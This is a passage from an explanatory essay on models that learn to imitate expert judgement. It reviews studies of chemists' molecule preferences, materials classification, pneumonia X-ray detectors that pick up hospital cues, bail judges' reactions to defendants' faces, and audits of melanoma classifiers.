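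Kutchukian and colleagues then trained two kinds of classifier on each chemist's choices. The first, a semi-naive Bayesian classifier, gives a fragment points for each of its properties, positive if the chemist tended to select fragments with that property and negative if not. It predicts approval when the total is above zero. It can also treat a combination of properties as a single property. The second, a random forest, takes a vote among 500 decision trees. The researchers had 72 measurements of each fragment, which they sorted into 14 kinds of property, such as size, polarity or the arrangement of rings.

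To find out how many kinds a chemist was using, they started with the Bayesian classifier that predicted best from one kind, then added another kind only if it raised the AUC by more than 0.009. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen approved item above a randomly chosen rejected one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

Most of the chemists were fairly predictable. A benchmark model, which used a standard but less readable description of the molecules, had an AUC above 0.7 for 15 of the 19, and the readable classifiers compared well with it. The readable classifiers also needed only one to three kinds of property for each chemist. The Bayesian classifier used one kind for one chemist, two for 16 and three for two. The random forest used one kind for nine chemists, two for nine and three for one.

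A chemist who relies mainly on one kind of property can still follow a complicated rule. Chemist 1 chose mainly by functional groups, the small clusters of atoms that give a molecule much of its chemical behaviour. This chemist liked a hydroxyl group together with a tertiary amine, unless the fragment also had a nitrogen or similar atom in an aromatic ring. A carboxylic acid could make such a ring acceptable. Chemist 3, by contrast, mostly preferred larger fragments.

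To check the method, Kutchukian and colleagues simulated chemists who followed one to four known rules and made mistakes 5% of the time. The classifiers recovered up to four rules, so the low number of rules found for real chemists does not appear to be a limit of the method. But real chemists were much less consistent than the simulated ones. On fragments they saw twice, the average similarity between a chemist's first and second selections was 0.52, where 1 means identical. This inconsistency would make a weak third or fourth criterion harder to detect, so the simulations probably overstate the method's sensitivity.

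### Where the chemists disagreed

The average similarity between two different chemists was only 0.28. Eight of the 19 chemists relied most on the arrangement of rings, far more than chance would predict, but they did not like the same rings. For example, chemist 10 favoured structures with one or two separate rings and avoided certain sets of three fused rings, while chemist 16 had the opposite preferences. The chemists also differed in strictness, with one approving 7% of the fragments, another 97%, and the average chemist 45%.

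At least three-quarters of the chemists agreed on only 8% of the fragments, rejecting 7% and approving 1%. Kutchukian and colleagues conclude that what little agreement there was concerned bad fragments. These figures are weaker evidence for that than they seem, because agreement exceeded chance for good fragments as well as bad ones. If 19 chemists each approved 45% of fragments at random, at least three-quarters of them would reject the same fragment about 2.8% of the time and approve the same one about 0.3% of the time. Chance alone would therefore make shared rejections ten times as common as shared approvals, whereas the actual ratio was between five and six.

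The choice of fragments also affected how much the 19 chemists agreed. Before they saw the collection, Novartis had removed fragments with unsuitable physical properties or unwanted substructures, and had used models of earlier chemists' judgements to help choose the rest. The chemists would presumably have agreed more on an unfiltered collection, where some fragments are obviously bad.

### Criteria the chemists did not know they used

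After the exercise, the chemists reported which properties they had considered. They named 8.1 on average, while the classifiers used an average of 2.1 or 1.6, depending on the method. For each property, Kutchukian and colleagues found no relation between whether a chemist named it and whether that chemist's classifiers used it. The two kinds of classifier tended to agree, although they work quite differently. Chemist 3 named several properties but left out size, which both classifiers ranked first. Chemist 10 did better, having written a list of features before starting and kept it at hand. Most of the list concerned rings, which were also important in the classifiers.

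With only 19 chemists, these tests could easily miss a moderate relation. Some of the unconfirmed reports may also be true. For example, a chemist may care about solubility but seldom need to act on it, because the company has already removed the insoluble fragments. With an AUC not far above 0.7, the models also leave much of a chemist's behaviour unexplained. These limitations do not easily account for the result for chemist 3, however, because the number of atoms was on the screen.

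The Novartis results suggest that an expert may be following a simple rule without noticing it, whereas people who propose to learn tacit criteria from experts' decisions often have in mind a judgement too complex to write down. The models predicted the chemists well partly because the chemists had simplified the task. For example, a model can match chemist 3 quite well by counting atoms. Such simplification makes experts easier to imitate accurately, but it also makes accuracy weaker evidence that a model has captured expertise.

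A 2026 article, *The Chemical Imitation Game*, gives chemists' intuition more credit. It argues that experienced chemists reason about causes, such as how the body will break a molecule down or whether it can be made affordably, and that training data capture this reasoning only in part. Both accounts could be right. Kutchukian and colleagues deliberately left out biological results, and a chemist looking at 500 structures in a batch has little time to think about metabolism. The same chemist might use far more information when choosing the next ten compounds for a project.

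Simple rules can predict well. Kutchukian and colleagues cite a comparison across 20 prediction problems in which two crude rules predicted new cases better than multiple regression, and Dawes found much the same with equal weights. Kutchukian and colleagues did not collect data on outcomes, so we cannot tell from their study whether larger fragments make better starting points, or therefore whether size was a criterion or a proxy.

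### How MolSkill learns a score from pairs

Eleven years later, Choung and colleagues collected more than 5,000 judgements from 35 Novartis chemists and released a model trained on them, called MolSkill. Earlier studies had asked chemists to rate or select molecules one at a time, so each chemist had to choose their own standard. Choung and colleagues instead showed chemists two molecules and asked which they would follow up in an early screening campaign. Two chemists can agree on that even if one approves 7% of molecules and the other approves 97%.

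The team first ran two trial rounds of 220 pairs, with 9 and then 14 chemists. Agreement between chemists, corrected for chance, was 0.40 in the first round and 0.32 in the second. Agreement between a chemist's first and second answers to the same pair was about 0.60 in both rounds. After the first round, chemists complained about pairs in which both molecules were plainly toxic, and the team removed molecules with chemical groups known to cause problems. For the main rounds, the team gave each pair to only one chemist and treated all the answers as coming from a single expert.

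The model gives each molecule m a score s(m). It converts the difference between two scores into a probability that a chemist will prefer the first molecule:

P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(i) − s(j))).

The scores work much like chess ratings, with molecules in place of players. If two molecules have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being chosen. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring molecule a probability of 73%, and a lead of two gives it 88%. (MolSkill's published scores run the other way, so lower is better.) Chemists don't supply the scores, so the model has to find ones that make their recorded choices likely.

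The training loss for one pair is −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the molecule the chemist chose. If the model gave that molecule 88%, the loss is 0.13. If it gave it 12%, the loss is 2.13, and training changes the network more. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding ten to every score would not change it. Choung and colleagues therefore added a very small penalty on large scores to keep them centred on zero. The network computes s(m) from counts of the substructures in the molecule and a list of standard chemical measurements.

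After every 1,000 answers, the team looked for pairs on which the current model's predictions were least certain. It ran the network 100 times on each pair, each time switching off a random fifth of the network's units, and favoured pairs whose predicted score difference varied most between runs. It also limited how often pairs could come from the same regions of chemistry.

On held-out pairs from the main rounds, MolSkill's AUC rose from about 0.60 with 1,000 pairs to above 0.74 with 5,000, and was still rising. On pairs from the trial rounds, it levelled off at about 0.75 after three batches. If the score differences for the two possible answers follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.75 corresponds roughly to choosing correctly in 68% of pairs. The kappas from the trial rounds correspond to two chemists making the same choice in about 66% to 70% of pairs, since either molecule in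 a pair was about equally likely to win. MolSkill therefore probably predicted a chemist's choices about as well as another chemist would have. By the calculation used earlier for research proposals, a perfect model of the consensus would choose correctly in roughly 80% of pairs.

This comparison does not show what is lost by pooling everyone's answers. If chemists 10 and 16 from the earlier study had both taken part, their opposite preferences for rings would have largely cancelled out. The score reflects the preferences that the chemists share, which may be what a company wants from a filter, but it cannot reproduce a specialist's disagreement with everyone else, even when the specialist has a good reason for it.

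### What the score measures

Choung and colleagues tested whether the chemists' preferences contained anything that existing software could not calculate. They compared MolSkill's scores with many standard measurements and found no correlation stronger than 0.4. The strongest was with QED, a formula for drug-likeness. They concluded that MolSkill's scores provide information independent of the existing measures.

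That conclusion is too strong. A correlation measures one property at a time and only detects straight-line relations. If chemists like medium-sized molecules and dislike both small and large ones, the correlation with size can be zero even though their choices depend on size. The score could also depend on several familiar measurements, each with a modest correlation, and many of those measurements are inputs to the network. The team had also excluded molecules with very high or very low QED beforehand, which narrows the range of QED and lowers its correlation with the score.

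In a better test in the same paper, the team checked whether MolSkill's score could separate approved drugs from molecules that a computer had assembled by working through possible combinations of atoms. MolSkill did this well, while QED struggled. But the drugs were also much larger than the computer's molecules, so the team repeated the comparison after removing the larger drugs. QED then separated the sets well over part of the smaller size range. For approved drugs of about 17 heavy atoms, both scores did little better than chance, and MolSkill had the advantage only when the set included molecules of more than 30 heavy atoms. After this stratified evaluation, Choung and colleagues accept that size could be a major reason for the original result.

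### Molecules designed to raise or lower the score

The team also connected MolSkill to a generative model that proposes new molecules, and had it produce 500 molecules with the score pushed in each direction. The molecules with unfavourable scores had long floppy chains, reactive groups and azides, which can be explosive. Those with favourable scores had a reasonable mix of rings and other carbon atoms and looked like ordinary drug candidates.

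Choung and colleagues judged that the favoured molecules looked reasonable, but they knew which molecules those were. The paper reports no new panel of chemists comparing the favoured molecules with others, and no laboratory work on them. A blind panel would have been easy to set up, because Novartis already had a website for showing pairs of molecules to 35 chemists. The paper mentions that Novartis uses MolSkill in several routine tasks, but gives no figures on how the chosen compounds fared.

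*A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities* (2025) uses 1,000 of the original pairs to test whether language models share chemists' preferences. Because the test reuses the chemists' original answers, it cannot show whether chemists would like the compounds that MolSkill's generator produces.

There is some reason to doubt that they always would. Choung and colleagues found it useful to stop or restrain the generator when scores approached the most extreme values in the original data, about plus or minus 9. Past that point it produced odd and sometimes chemically impossible molecules. The team thought the generator was exploiting the score in regions where the model had no training data. This is mild over-optimisation, and people noticed it because impossible molecules are easy to spot.

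### Asking chemists a narrower question

Choung and colleagues admit that "Which do you prefer?" is a vague question. Neeser, Correia and Schwaller (2023), in *FSscore*, criticise MolSkill for this vagueness and ask chemists only which of two molecules would be easier to make. Their model also uses the difference between two molecules' scores, but most of its training does not involve experts. It first learns from a large record of published reactions, on the assumption that the product of a reaction is harder to make than its ingredients. Chemists then correct it for the kind of molecule they work on, with as few as 20 to 50 labelled pairs.

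Fifty pairs were enough to raise the AUC to 0.992 on one collection of molecules that are easy or hard to synthesise. Every hard molecule in that collection contains an atom that bridges two parts of a ring. Neeser and colleagues call the collection an ideal proof of concept for that reason, but a model could score well on it by learning to detect the bridge without learning what else makes a molecule hard to synthesise.

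PROTACs were a harder test. These large molecules consist of two working ends and a linker, and chemists can make the three parts separately and join them. Existing scores tend to rate PROTACs as difficult to make because they are big, but the specialist whom Neeser and colleagues consulted considered most of them fairly easy. The experts knew that size was a misleading proxy, and their labels reflected this. After training on those labels, the model rated PROTACs as easier overall, but its accuracy at picking the easier of two PROTACs rose only from 53% to 57%, and its AUC from 0.43 to 0.52. It may have learned that PROTACs are generally easier to make than they look, but not much about which ones are easy.

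Neeser and colleagues also checked generated molecules against a commercial catalogue, rather than relying on opinion. They used FSscore to steer a generator that was designing molecules to fit a dopamine receptor. At least 40% of the molecules were in the catalogue, compared with 17% when they steered with an older rule-based score. In one version, the model learned from that same catalogue as it went along, which makes its success less impressive. The other version learned from a chemist's labels and also beat the older score. The molecules designed with FSscore were predicted to fit the receptor somewhat less well. A catalogue listing is good evidence that somebody can supply a molecule, but it isn't evidence of medical value.

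The same approach has been applied to synthesis routes, the sequences of reactions used to make a molecule. *Machine Learning Checklist V 1.0* (Guo and Kabeshov, 2025) describes a model trained on routes published in a medicinal chemistry journal between 2000 and 2020. Expert chemists examined the model's scores and helped translate them into "Good", "Plausible" and "Bad", and the checklist reports that these grades matched expert judgement well. It also reports that the project did not compare the model with simple models, so it is unclear whether counting the steps in a route would match expert judgement nearly as well.

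### Taking a preference apart

*Towards Interpretable Models of Chemist Preferences for Human-in-the-Loop Assisted Drug Discovery* (Nahal, Heinonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a model meant to show why a chemist likes or dislikes a molecule. Three experts rated 150 molecules that a generator had designed for the same dopamine receptor, and the team turned each rating into a like or a dislike. The model calculates the probability that an expert will like a molecule from a weighted sum of ten familiar properties, with separate weights for each expert. The method assumes that most weights are close to zero, so that only a few properties stand out, and it reports how uncertain each weight is.

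The results showed that expert 1 paid most attention to substructures that chemists regard as warning signs, expert 2 to how fat-soluble the molecule was, and expert 3 to ease of synthesis. This matched what the experts said about themselves, and Nahal and colleagues treat the match as validation.

Kutchukian and colleagues had given good reason not to judge a model by whether it matches the criteria experts say they use, and Nahal and colleagues cite them on this point. In a random forest trained on the same ratings, molecular weight was important for predicting the ratings of experts 2 and 3, who had not mentioned it. Nahal and colleagues count this against the random forest, although it predicted the ratings more accurately. But the experts may equally have used molecular weight without reporting it, like chemist 3. The three experts were co-authors of the paper, and the team fitted the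 models to all 150 molecules without keeping any back for testing.

All three experts also gave heavy weight to predicted activity at the receptor. Two of them said they had no particular knowledge of the receptor or of molecules that bind to it. But the screen displayed a computer's estimate of activity next to each molecule, so they most likely used that number. In that case, part of what the model learned as expert preference was another model's output. The team could have tested this by hiding the number, or by changing it while keeping the molecule the same.

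### Materials Expert-AI and a known criterion

In all these studies, nobody knew what the experts were looking for. Liu, Jovanovic and colleagues (2023) came closer to having a known answer in *Materials Expert-Artificial Intelligence for Materials Discovery*. They chose a materials science problem for which members of the team had already worked out a criterion by hand, and checked whether a model would find it.

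The team wanted to recognise topological semimetals, materials in which two electron energy bands cross along a line, giving them unusual electronic properties. They considered only crystals that contain flat square grids of atoms. *The role of delocalized chemical bonding in square-net-based topological semimetals* (2020) had used assumptions about chemical bonding to derive a simple test for which of these crystals are topological semimetals. The test divides the distance between neighbouring atoms in the grid by the distance from the grid to the nearest atom outside it. When this ratio, called the tolerance factor, is small, the other atoms are relatively far away and disturb the grid less, so the crystal is more likely to be a topological semimetal. A cut-off of about 0.96 best separates topological semimetals from the other crystals, but the two classes overlap near 1.

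Liu and colleagues described 879 compounds by 12 features, including the two distances but not their ratio. An expert labelled each compound, mainly by comparing a chart of its energy bands with the pattern expected of a topological semimetal. The team trained its model on 861 of them. The model, a Gaussian process, assumes that similar compounds tend to have the same label, and learns what counts as similar. For two compounds that differ by a in one feature and b in another, it measures their separation as

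M₁₁a² + 2M₁₂ab + M₂₂b²,

where training sets the values of M. If M₁₂ is negative, raising both features together changes the separation less than raising one and lowering the other. That suggests that the ratio of the two features matters. If M₁₂ is positive, their product is the better guess.

Five pairs of features stood out. One was the pair of distances in the tolerance factor, with the sign that indicates a ratio. The other four gave new formulas, one of which separated the classes better than the tolerance factor did. The remaining three suggested a role for a type of bonding shared among more than two atoms, which chemists had not previously connected with topological semimetals.

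This is the most direct check on a learned criterion among the chemistry cases, but the team had made the task much easier. Twelve features form only 66 pairs, so five pairs drawn at random would include the right one about one time in thirteen. An imitation model that reads whole research proposals has no such short list of features. The experts had also chosen the features and the family of crystals. The first trial runs included all the compounds and found no strong relations, and the team then used its knowledge of chemistry to divide the compounds into groups.

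The labels also differ from those in the drug studies because they mostly record what an expert saw in a chart of the material's electronic structure. That is much closer to a fact about the material than a chemist's liking for a fragment is. The model may therefore have learned a regularity in nature that the experts had also noticed, rather than a rule they followed implicitly. That would arguably be more useful, but it would be weaker evidence that training on opinions can recover a tacit criterion.

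Liu and colleagues also used the new formulas to look for labelling mistakes. They recalculated the electronic structure of compounds whose labels disagreed with the formulas and corrected 48 labels, after which the two classes separated more cleanly. Some improvement was bound to follow, because they rechecked only those compounds. Any wrong label that agreed with the formulas would have stayed in place. Rechecking a random sample of the other compounds would have shown how common such labels were.

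*From Prediction to Physical Meaning in Materials AI* (2026) points out that held-out accuracy does little to show whether a model has learned a proxy, in materials as in other fields. The published version of the project, *Materials Expert-Artificial Intelligence for materials discovery* (2025), adds a test in which a model trained only on the square-grid compounds correctly classified topological insulators, a related class of material, among crystals with the structure of rock salt. A proxy that worked only in square-grid crystals would probably have failed this test.

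## Models of doctors and judges who read images

Most of the chemistry models took named measurements as input, such as the number of atoms in a molecule, so researchers could check which measurements a model used. A model that reads X-rays or photographs gets only pixels, which mean nothing individually. Researchers therefore study such a model mostly by choosing which pictures to test it on, or by altering a picture and seeing how the output changes.

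### Pneumonia and the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, built the detector mentioned earlier, which could distinguish X-rays from different hospitals. They used 158,323 chest X-rays: 112,120 from the Clinical Center of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana.

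The labels came from radiologists' written reports. In Indiana, people read the reports and recorded the findings. At the NIH, a program did this with hand-written rules, and at Mount Sinai, a program learned to do it from 405 reports that people had labelled. The network therefore learned to predict whether a radiologist had mentioned pneumonia. This is not quite the same as predicting whether the patient had it, because doctors diagnose pneumonia from symptoms as well as from the image.

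By these labels, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Mount Sinai's patients were sicker, and many were too unstable to travel to the radiology department. But its labelling program also used a looser standard, counting an X-ray as positive whenever the radiologist raised pneumonia as a possibility. So knowing which hospital an X-ray came from would have helped a model predict the label even if pneumonia had been equally common at all three.

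Zech and colleagues trained a network on the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays together. Its AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

A rule that ranked X-rays only by hospital scored 0.861 on the two-hospital test. Mount Sinai supplied about 92% of the positive X-rays in the test, and the NIH supplied about 80% of the negative ones. In a randomly chosen pair of one positive and one negative, the positive comes from Mount Sinai and the negative from the NIH about 73% of the time, and the rule ranks them correctly. About 25% of the time both come from the same hospital, and the rule has to guess, so it is right for half of those pairs. Adding 0.73 to half of 0.25 gives about 0.86.

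When Zech and colleagues tested the network within each hospital, where recognising the hospital couldn't help it, the AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. Its score in Indiana was slightly above both, so the results don't show that it read lungs worse there than at the hospitals it was trained on. The original figure of 0.931 was inflated, and anyone could have found this out by splitting the original test set by hospital.

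To check whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, the team built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC on new X-rays from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
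| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The better the hospital predicted the label, the better the network did on the hospitals it was trained on. A developer who had only the third column would have picked the network in the top row, which did worst in Indiana. The Indiana figures are rough, because only 39 of the X-rays there were positive. The 95% confidence interval for 0.641 extends up to 0.730, and the one for 0.732 extends down to 0.645. The gains on the training hospitals are much more certain.

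The team also trained a separate network to identify the hospital each X-ray came from, and it got all but 14 of 30,450 NIH and Mount Sinai test X-rays right. This proves that the X-rays contain information about the hospital, but only the experiment with pneumonia rates shows that the pneumonia networks used it.

Covering the metal token would not have solved the problem. Zech and colleagues divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions and found that, on average, about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Training at a single hospital would not have solved it either. At Mount Sinai, pneumonia was more common on the wards than in the emergency department, and a network could tell portable X-rays from the two departments apart without a mistake. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with light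 and dark reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they went through the images by hand.

Testing at a new hospital can expose a proxy that varies between hospitals, but not one that holds everywhere. Zech and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a tube into the chest. A network could learn to detect the tube and do well at every hospital. It would then miss newly arrived patients who have no tube yet and still need a diagnosis. To find this fault, someone has to think of the tube and test the network on untreated patients.

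### Altering faces to find out what judges respond to

An auditor who doesn't know what the proxy might be needs a method for finding candidates. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) developed one in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, using the decisions of American bail judges. The predicted judge described earlier had only the case file, but Ludwig and Mullainathan also used the defendant's mug shot.

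The data covered 51,751 arrests in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, from 2017 to 2020. Judges jailed the defendant in about 23% of them. One model predicted the judge's decision from the charge, criminal record, age and sex, and another predicted it from the defendant's photograph alone. The two models together had an AUC of 0.780, and the photograph model alone had 0.625. Guessing has an AUC of 0.5, so the photograph model alone achieved 45% (0.125/0.280) of the combined models' improvement over guessing. Measured by R², the share of the variation in decisions that a model accounts for, the proportion was 27% (0.03/0.11).

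Ludwig and Mullainathan therefore write that the face explains between a quarter and nearly half of the predictable variation in judges' decisions, but the two models together account for only 11% of all the variation. The estimates of a quarter and nearly half also include what the face shows about the defendant's sex and approximate age, which are already in the file.

Comparing the photograph model with features that earlier research had linked to people's reactions gives a fairer measure of what it found that was new. Age, sex, race, skin tone, and strangers' ratings of how attractive, competent, dominant and trustworthy each person looked explained 1.6% of the variation in judges' decisions. Adding the model's prediction raised this to 3.7%. The increase of 2.1 percentage points is a small share of the total variation, but it is more than all the other features explained together.

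Ludwig and Mullainathan paid people to look at pairs of real defendants, matched on sex, race and approximate age, and pick the one a judge would be more likely to jail. The participants did only modestly better than chance, and their guesses captured little of what the model used.

Comparing real photographs is hard because any two faces differ in countless ways, most of which are irrelevant. The solution was to generate pairs of faces that differed in as little else as possible. Ludwig and Mullainathan used a generative adversarial network, which learns to make realistic pictures by trying to fool a second network that learns to spot fakes. Starting from one synthetic face, they changed it in the direction that most raised the predicted chance of jail, and then in the direction that most lowered it. The procedure then went as follows:

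1. Online workers saw pairs of altered faces and guessed which one the model rated as more likely to be jailed. They earned money for correct answers and got feedback, and their accuracy rose from slightly above 50% to nearly 70%.
2. The workers described the difference in their own words.
3. Other workers rated real arrest photographs for the feature described, and the researchers checked whether the ratings correlated with the model's predictions.
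4. The researchers generated new pairs that did not differ in that feature, and started again.

Ludwig and Mullainathan asked workers to name the differences, because they might have read their own ideas into the faces if they had done it themselves. A sizeable share of the workers independently named the same feature, which makes it less likely that the workers imagined it.

The first feature was how well-groomed the person looked, and the second was how heavy (wide, round or puffy) the face was. Judges jailed the best-groomed quarter of defendants 5.5 percentage points less often than the worst-groomed quarter, and the heaviest-faced quarter 7 points less often than the least heavy-faced. For comparison, the gap in jailing rates between people arrested for violent and non-violent offences was 4.8 points.

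Grooming and heaviness explain only part of the face's influence. The quarter of defendants whom the photograph model rated most likely to be jailed were jailed at a rate 20.4 percentage points higher than the quarter it rated least likely. The same comparison gives a gap about one-fourth as large for grooming alone and about one-third as large for heaviness. These gaps can't simply be added, because the two features may overlap. Much of what the model learned remains unidentified, though more rounds might identify some of it.

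### Whether judges use the face, and whether they should

Altering a picture and running the model again shows what changes the model's output, but not whether the same thing changes a judge's decision. Judges also hear from the police and lawyers, and something they hear might be correlated with a tidy appearance. Ludwig and Mullainathan found that looking well-groomed and having a heavy face did not seem to be simply stand-ins for drug use, mental illness or poverty. They also ran an experiment in which ordinary people acted as judges, each seeing a criminal record and a photograph that the researchers had altered at random. Participants were more likely to jail people whose faces looked less groomed or less heavy. Because the alterations were random, the faces must have caused the difference. Running the same experiment with real judges would show whether faces affect their decisions too.

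Staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society did not know about either feature, although they see these decisions all the time. This is reasonable but somewhat indirect evidence for an unstated cue, since the staff were not judges. A judge may be aware of being more lenient with people who look tidy and not say so.

The law tells judges to consider the risk that a defendant will flee or be arrested again, so using the face might be defensible, in a narrow sense, if it indicated that risk. Ludwig and Mullainathan tested whether risk explains how judges respond to faces. The jailing rate rises by 0.61 when a defendant's predicted risk of rearrest rises by one unit, and by 0.70 when the photograph model's prediction rises by one unit. If judges reacted to faces only as a sign of risk, a one-unit rise in the photograph model's prediction would have to correspond to a rise of 0.70/0.61,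 or 1.14, units in actual risk. Among released defendants, it corresponded to a rise of only 0.61.

The selective labels problem comes in here, because nobody can observe rearrests among the people whom judges jailed. Jailed defendants were 23.3% of the total, so for the overall figure to reach 1.14, theirs would have to be A in

0.767 × 0.61 + 0.233 × A = 1.14,

which makes A about 2.88, nearly five times the figure for released defendants. Ludwig and Mullainathan consider this implausible and tentatively conclude that judges are making a mistake. The calculation assumes that judges react to risk they read in a face as strongly as to risk they read in a file. It also relies on rearrests, which are decisions by police officers who may react to faces too. That would probably make the face look more informative about crime than it is, so it is not much of a defence of the judges.

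An imitation model given the photographs would learn this reaction. As with the names at St George's, copying the bias would only improve the model's match with the experts.

To check their results, Ludwig and Mullainathan also set aside 19,009 arrests, which they did not analyse until a journal had accepted the paper. The main findings were similar in those cases. But the method can find only what people can put into words. If a model responds to something nobody has a concept for, workers who look at the pairs won't be able to describe it.

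### Dermatologists who named what changed

Online workers can recognise an untidy face but would struggle to describe a skin lesion. So in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues asked two dermatologists to name the differences. The journal version appeared in December 2023 as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*.

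They examined five classifiers designed to distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless lesions that look like it. Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection are smartphone apps. DeepDerm is a reproduction of a famous academic system, and ModelDerm is another academic system. The team built the fifth, SIIM-ISIC, to resemble the winner of a 2020 competition.

For each classifier, the team trained generators that took a picture of a lesion and produced two versions, one that the classifier called benign and one that it called malignant. These are called counterfactual images because they show how the picture would have to differ for the classifier to change its decision. An earlier version of the technique could also alter things the classifier ignored, so the team changed the training to discourage this. The dermatologists separately reviewed thousands of these images in random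 order, without knowing which version was which. They said which of the two looked more like melanoma and described any differences in their own words.

For all five classifiers, the most common difference was how dark the lesion was. The classifiers generally treated darker lesions as more dangerous, as dermatologists do. The exception was ModelDerm when judging pictures taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument. Its training data included no such pictures.

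Some classifiers also responded to differences unrelated to the lesion, such as hair, the texture of the surrounding skin, or how pink the whole picture was. Darker surrounding skin made all five more likely to call a lesion malignant. This effect was most prominent in SIIM-ISIC, which was trained only on light skin. The generated images could not show whether skin tone or lighting was the cause, because either could make a picture darker.

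DeGrave and colleagues could test the effect of pinkness directly, because a simple program can change an image's colour without changing anything else. They shifted the colour of 20,260 images and ran the classifiers again. Making the images pinker shifted DeepDerm's predictions towards benign and Scanoma's towards malignant, as the dermatologists' descriptions had suggested. No equally simple program can add hair or remove skin grooves, so the evidence for most of the other features depends on the generator having changed only what affected the classifiers' predictions.

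The audit also does not rank the features by importance. How often the dermatologists mentioned a feature depends on how common it is in the pictures, how easily the generator can alter it, and how readily a person notices it. A colour shift too slight for either dermatologist to notice could change a classifier's output a great deal.

### Expert labels and biopsies

These classifiers count as imitation models if their labels came from dermatologists' opinions rather than from biopsies, in which a pathologist examines the tissue under a microscope. A biopsy result is much closer to the disease itself.

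| Classifier | Training pictures | Likely basis of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| SIIM-ISIC | Dermatoscope images from the ISIC archive | Mostly biopsies |
| DeepDerm | ISIC images and clinical photographs from online sources | Probably a mixture |
| ModelDerm | Clinical photographs, some public and some private | Uncertain, probably a mixture |
| Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection | Unpublished | Unknown |

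The entry for SIIM-ISIC is inferred from the ISIC images that DeGrave and colleagues used in their own tests. Biopsies had settled the diagnosis for about 65% of those images, and repeated imaging that showed no change had settled it for another 18%. The label rested on experts agreeing about a single image for only 6%. Diagnoses for clinical photographs are often less certain. DeGrave and colleagues warn that the diagnoses in one large collection taken from online atlases may not come from biopsies.

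If that inference is right, better labels did not protect SIIM-ISIC from proxies. A biopsy can correct a dermatologist's mistaken opinion, but it doesn't change the lighting or skin tone in the training pictures. Biopsies also introduce verification bias, because doctors usually biopsy lesions that already worry them.

The audit doesn't establish which proxies came from dermatologists, because it lacked separate sets of labels for the same pictures. DeGrave and colleagues found no dermatological literature that treats hair or pinkness of the surrounding skin as a usual sign of melanoma. But judges' guidelines don't mention grooming either, so a proxy's absence from the literature doesn't show that experts ignore it. A better test would be to change only the colour of a picture and ask dermatologists for a diagnosis. The classifier might have copied a habit of theirs if their diagnoses shifted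 in the same direction as its own, but it must have found the proxy in the pictures if their diagnoses didn't shift.

Agreement with the dermatologists was also a poor guide to accuracy. Scanoma agreed with them most closely about which of two generated images looked more like melanoma, but other classifiers predicted the actual diagnoses better. All five classifiers did poorly on photographs from Stanford's clinics that none had trained on.

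### Newer ways of making the images

Several later projects have extended this kind of audit or improved the pictures. Google Research's *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* describes classifiers that read chest X-rays and photographs of the eye. One of them could predict a patient's race from a chest X-ray. A model trained on doctors' decisions could therefore treat patients differently by race even if its developer had removed race from the file.

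In 2025, *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* presented a method for altering retinal images with diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise. The method can add signs of disease to a healthy eye while preserving the pattern of blood vessels that identifies the patient, and specialists judged the results realistic. This helps people who have to name what changed, but a realistic picture can still mislead them about what the classifier responds to. If two signs of a disease usually occur together, a generator trained for realism may add both, even though the classifier responds to only one.

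*Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care*, a review from September 2026, lists competing requirements for such images. They should change as little as possible, be faithful to the model, be medically plausible, and preserve legitimate correlations between features. An auditor who wants to separate two correlated features may have to break the correlation and accept some images that no doctor would see.

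One way to test a generator is to compare its changes with a known answer. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, a survey from March 2026, describes a system that adds disease patterns to brain scans or removes them, and reports that these patterns correlated highly with the true ones. This result is encouraging for both the generator and the classifier. An auditor could test whether a generator reveals hidden proxies by training a classifier to use one, such as a mark in the corner of the image, and checking whether people who see only the generated images can find it.

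### Knee pain that radiologists' grades leave out

All these methods test for something a model uses and perhaps shouldn't. An imitation model may also fail to use something important because the experts never used it, and altering pictures will not reveal that. Finding such an omission requires comparing the experts' labels with another source of information.

Radiologists grade knee arthritis from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which doctors developed decades ago in white British populations. In the United States, Black patients report much more knee pain than other patients, even when their X-rays have the same grade. The extra pain might come from outside the knee, such as from stress, or from something inside the knee that the grade doesn't measure.

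American researchers trained a network to predict from a knee X-ray how much pain the patient reported in that knee. They used data on 4,172 people who had knee arthritis or were at high risk of it, and kept 1,295 of them for testing. The network's predictions accounted for 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the radiologists' grade.

On a scale of 100 points, Black patients' pain was 10.6 points worse on average. Among patients with the same grade, the gap was 9.7 points, so the grade accounted for about 9% of it. Among patients with the same score from the network, the gap was 6.1 points, so the score accounted for 43%. The network's score also accounted for more of the extra pain among patients with low incomes or less education than the grade did.

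A model that imitated the radiologists perfectly would have accounted for 9% of the racial gap, as their grades do. Removing their inconsistency might have improved on that slightly, as it did in Goldberg's models of the psychologists. But training on the grades would not teach a model to detect a kind of damage that the grades leave out.

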